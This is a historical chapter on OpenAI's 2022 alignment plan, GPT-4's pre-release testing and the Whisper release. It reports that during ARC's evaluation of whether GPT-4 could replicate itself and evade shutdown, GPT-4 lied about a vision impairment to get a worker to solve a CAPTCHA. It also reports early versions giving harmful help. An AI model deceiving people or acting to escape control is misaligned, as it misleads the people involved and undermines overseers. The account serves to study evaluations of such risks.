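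### Useful before dangerous

OpenAI conceded that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment. People at MIRI gave a reason to expect this, arguing that good alignment research takes creative planning towards a goal and that a system very good at such planning is dangerous in itself.

Leike thought much weaker systems could help. He gave the example of an AI that proves theorems, whose proofs an ordinary program can check. Systems like that now exist, and they seem fairly safe to learn from. But they help only with questions that someone can state as a theorem, which excludes much of alignment research. He also suggested measuring whether models could copy themselves out of a company's computers and comparing this with how useful they were for research, which would at least test the premise directly.

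Another worry was that the plan would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Leike himself wrote that most daily alignment work is ordinary machine learning, so an AI that can do it can also make AI more capable. The reader who answered MIRI's challenge doubted that OpenAI could build assistants useful only for alignment, or restrict general assistants to alignment work.

Leike replied that companies would automate machine learning research anyway. He also told Filan that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. This depends on what "equally" means. If 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment, adding 10,000 AI researchers to each field lowers the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. Making every person ten times as productive leaves it at 10 to 1. The outcome depends largely on how a company divides its computing power between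 the two fields. OpenAI made a promise about that division in 2023.

### Superalignment and the later evidence

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, a total that Leike told Wiblin included everything on order. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a newsletter post about the announcement, welcomed the commitment but said it was unclear how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

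The team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He had argued that automation would make it easier to shift resources towards alignment, but his experience suggests that a company may not do so even after a public promise. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to the copy of his homepage on Longterm Wiki. Schulman also moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later.

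Leike still thinks AI should take over much of the research. According to the wiki page *Jan Leike*, he argued in *Alignment Is Not Solved But Increasingly Looks Solvable* that developers are aligning existing models fairly well. He said that if they can be really confident in those models, a system slightly short of superintelligence could do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work in a few months. The argument still depends on whether people can tell when such confidence is justified, which was already the hard part in 2022.

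Evidence on whether such systems are easy to align is mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use them as research assistants. But in *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody had yet seen how current systems would handle it.

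## August and September: GPT-4 tested in private, Whisper released openly

When OpenAI published its alignment plan, it was already testing GPT-4, a much more capable model than any it had on sale. The public learned about the model only on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released it. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, the company said it was using the model to help people evaluate AI outputs, as the plan's second pillar proposed. Most of what is known about the model's first months comes from documents OpenAI published that day or later and from testers' later accounts.

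OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says training ended in August 2022. This almost certainly means pretraining, because OpenAI kept fine-tuning the model for months, using the testers' findings. For much of the testing, OpenAI used GPT-4-early, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions but with few safeguards. Outside experts had found the base model, which had only been pretrained, too hard to work with. According to the launch post, the base model needs carefully written prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions". GPT-3 had the same problem with the moon landing.

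OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the system card that it had begun safety testing before August, using earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before training ended. August still matters because most of GPT-4's abilities came from pretraining. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model did as well on average as the version fine-tuned with RLHF.

### Predicting the result of the training run

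A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know beforehand how it should turn out. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company explained that it had trained much smaller models by the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = a · C^b + c

L is the final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. OpenAI reported it in bits per word. A loss of one bit corresponds to giving the correct word a probability of one half, and two bits to one quarter. C is the compute used in training. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used.

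OpenAI did not publish the constants, but made-up ones show how the method works. If GPT-4's compute is counted as 1, and a = 0.3, b = −0.15 and c = 1, then a model with 1/10,000 of the compute has a loss of 0.3 × 10,000^0.15 + 1, or about 2.2 bits, and GPT-4 has a loss of 1.3 bits. OpenAI instead started with the measured losses of the small models, found the constants that fitted them best, and calculated GPT-4's loss at C = 1.

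OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's loss lies almost exactly on the curve in the chart OpenAI published. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute and the curve's constants.

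Loss also reveals little about what a model can do. OpenAI therefore tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with up to 1/1,000 of its compute. The formula was similar:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

The left side is an average over the problems, and lower is better. A problem the model solves in half its attempts contributes 0.69, and one it solves in a tenth contributes 2.3. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It reported that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

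Some abilities could not be predicted. One test, called Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI could therefore predict the model's loss in advance but still needed people to find out what the model would do.

### The outside testers

In August, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and more than 50 had taken part by the time it launched. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, disinformation, law, education, healthcare and alignment research. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, had people test the model in those areas, added safeguards and tested again.

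OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers had introduced biases. It had picked people with research or professional experience of the risks, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries. This probably favoured dangers that academics and AI companies already worried about. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen testers for *OpenAI's red team*, in the Financial Times. Only one tester, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo, came from Africa.

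According to Murgia, the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Fifty people would therefore have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total. That is at most about one person's working year, spread over a dozen fields.

One tester, Nathan Labenz, seems to have done far more. Labenz, a co-founder of the video company Waymark, got access to GPT-4 in August 2022 because his company was an OpenAI customer. He asked whether there was a safety review, joined it, and spent two months testing the model for 80 hours a week. He gave this account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, after the board had dismissed Altman. His total of nearly 700 hours is well above Murgia's range, although she lists him among her interviewees.

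Labenz thought the project "wasn't up to par". He counted about 30 participants, only half of them active, and said that OpenAI gave them little guidance. Many underestimated the model because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's count of 50 testers may be higher because more people joined after he left.

### What can be dated to the quarter

Labenz gives the clearest account of GPT-4 in its first weeks. The version he received tried to satisfy any request. When he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Late in his two months of testing, OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. He finished at the end of October, so this second result probably dates from after September.

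Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the other dated account in *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay reprinted by SHRM. He recalled challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for college credit. He expected this to take two or three years, but in September the company showed him a model that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Business Insider, reporting on a later podcast, put the demonstration in August.

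Gates called the model "GPT", and Business Insider called it ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet released at the time of the demonstration. The model was very probably GPT-4. The demonstration was prepared for Gates and wasn't a controlled test, but GPT-4 also got the top grade on this exam in the results OpenAI published in March 2023.

Most of the testers' other findings are undated. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent and, with added tools, to find somewhere to have it made. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, was surprised by how detailed the model's help with a cyberattack was, but saw its answers become considerably safer as testing continued. The testing lasted about six months, so any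 of this could have happened after September.

Labenz says he also approached a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. He says OpenAI then removed Labenz from the project for talking to outsiders. If his account is accurate, at least one board member knew little about the company's most important model more than two months after a customer had started using it.

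### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this system could use a cloud server and a little money to earn more, set up more copies of itself and become harder to shut down, all without human help.

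ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at this. Its tests included making sensible plans, setting up another language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one case, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI said it had picked its examples to illustrate particular concerns, so this one shows that the model could deceive someone but not how often it would.

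The overall result is reassuring only for the versions ARC tested. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. The Federation of American Scientists quoted ARC as calling its own testing "insufficient for many reasons". A follow-up from August 2023, *ARC Evals new report*, found that GPT-4-launch completed three more of its tasks than GPT-4-early, so the extra training that made GPT-4 more likely to refuse harmful requests did not make it less capable of acting alone. The report still considered it highly unlikely that casual users could get the model close to surviving and spreading on its own without fine-tuning it.

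OpenAI did not say when ARC ran the original tests. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) appeared on 17 March, three days after the launch. (METR is the later name of ARC's evaluation team.)

### Six months or eight

OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies and lower safety standards. The system card gives this as one reason OpenAI spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. An earlier version of the card said eight months. The revision that changed this to six also added the footnote about testing earlier checkpoints.

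The launch came about six and a half months after the end of August. Eight months would put the start in mid-July, which could make sense if OpenAI had originally counted the tests on earlier checkpoints. The company did not explain the change in the card.

How OpenAI used that time matters more than its length. In the launch post, OpenAI described "6 months iteratively aligning" GPT-4, with improvements in factuality, refusals and how well users could steer it. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, spoke of more than six months of "evaluating, testing, and improving". Any company would do much of this work before selling a language model.

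OpenAI was thinking about products from the beginning. The August email that gave Labenz access invited him to explore "new potential features and products". But the company could have sold a less restricted version sooner, and Labenz already preferred that version to a search engine. Some of the six-month delay was therefore probably due to safety, but not all of it was.

It is also hard to measure how much safer the model became over those months. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, though the relevant comparison would be with GPT-4-early. In the system card's examples, GPT-4-launch refuses many requests that GPT-4-early had answered. But a phishing prompt that Labenz wrote during the testing kept working on every version of GPT-4 until the one released in November 2023.

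OpenAI had also asked forecasters with good track records how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow it down. OpenAI noted that its recent releases had shown that a quiet launch can have limited effect, but it gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay and did not publish how much the forecasters expected the delay to help.

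### Whisper

On 21 September, with GPT-4 still secret, OpenAI let anyone download Whisper, a system that turns speech into text. In doing so, it gave up the kind of control it had kept over DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *Introducing Whisper* (2022) announced the release of the trained models and the code needed to run them, though not the training data. According to *Whisper Is a Python-Based Robust Open Source Multilingual Speech Recognition Network*, the software came under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it with few conditions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases 1.6 Billion Parameter Multilingual Speech Recognition AI Whisper* quoted users joking that OpenAI was "finally living up to their name".

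Whisper's main novelty was the amount of data. For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. An earlier project that combined seven carefully transcribed datasets had reached 5,140 hours. Whisper's data included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English text, from which it learned to translate.

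Many of the transcripts were bad. Some were the output of other speech recognisers, and Whisper might have learned to copy their mistakes. The researchers removed transcripts that showed signs of this, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. After training a first model, they also checked the sources on which it made the most errors and removed the low-quality ones.

Whisper processes speech in four steps:

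1. It cuts the audio into 30-second chunks.
2. It turns each chunk into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands, measured every hundredth of a second.
3. A neural network called the encoder converts the chart into lists of numbers that represent the sound.
4. A second network, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece, using the encoder's output and what it has written so far. Special markers at the start identify the language and tell the decoder whether to transcribe or translate.

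Researchers usually judge such systems by their word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

On LibriSpeech, a well-known test made from audiobooks, the best systems had reached an error rate of 1.4%, compared with a reported 5.8% for humans. But on other recordings, systems trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues pointed out that the comparison had been unfair, because the systems had been trained on the same kind of recording and the people had not. They tested Whisper without training it on any of the test datasets. On the datasets other than LibriSpeech, it made 55.2% fewer errors on average than a model that did equally well on LibriSpeech.

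Most figures in the current paper come from an improved model that OpenAI trained for longer and released later, but InfoQ had already reported 55% in October 2022, so the original was about as good. The researchers also standardised spelling and formatting before counting errors. This cut the error rate by up to half on several datasets, and they admitted that their rules might favour Whisper's style.

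### Words nobody said

A decoder that predicts likely text can also write things nobody said. Early versions of Whisper often guessed the speaker's name, nearly always wrongly, because many training transcripts included names. A short round of fine-tuning fixed that problem. OpenAI warned at the release that other invented text could still appear, and *OpenAI open-sources Whisper, a multilingual speech recognition system* also noted higher error rates in languages with little training data.

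Koenecke and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *Careless Whisper*, using recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for people who paused for longer, as many people with aphasia do. One false sentence in a hundred recordings barely changes the average error rate, but it could matter a great deal in a medical record.

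### The YouTube transcripts

In April 2024 the New York Times gave another explanation of why OpenAI had built Whisper. Metz, Kang and colleagues reported in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* that the company had been running out of good English text and wanted to get more from YouTube videos. According to unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, a team transcribed over a million hours of video and used the text to train GPT-4, although some employees worried that this broke YouTube's rules. Two of these people said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped collect the videos himself. OpenAI told the newspaper that it puts together a unique dataset for each model, which neither confirms nor denies the story.

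The account is plausible. Brockman co-wrote the Whisper paper with five others, and OpenAI could have used the system internally long before releasing it. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech would yield about 9 billion words. OpenAI has said only that GPT-4 was trained on publicly available and licensed data, so outsiders can't check whether those transcripts were included.

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) called Whisper the most prominent example of training on huge amounts of imperfectly transcribed speech, but said another design, the Conformer, had achieved the best results on many benchmarks. By October 2026, OpenAI had added a note to its 2022 Whisper announcement directing readers to its current transcription models.
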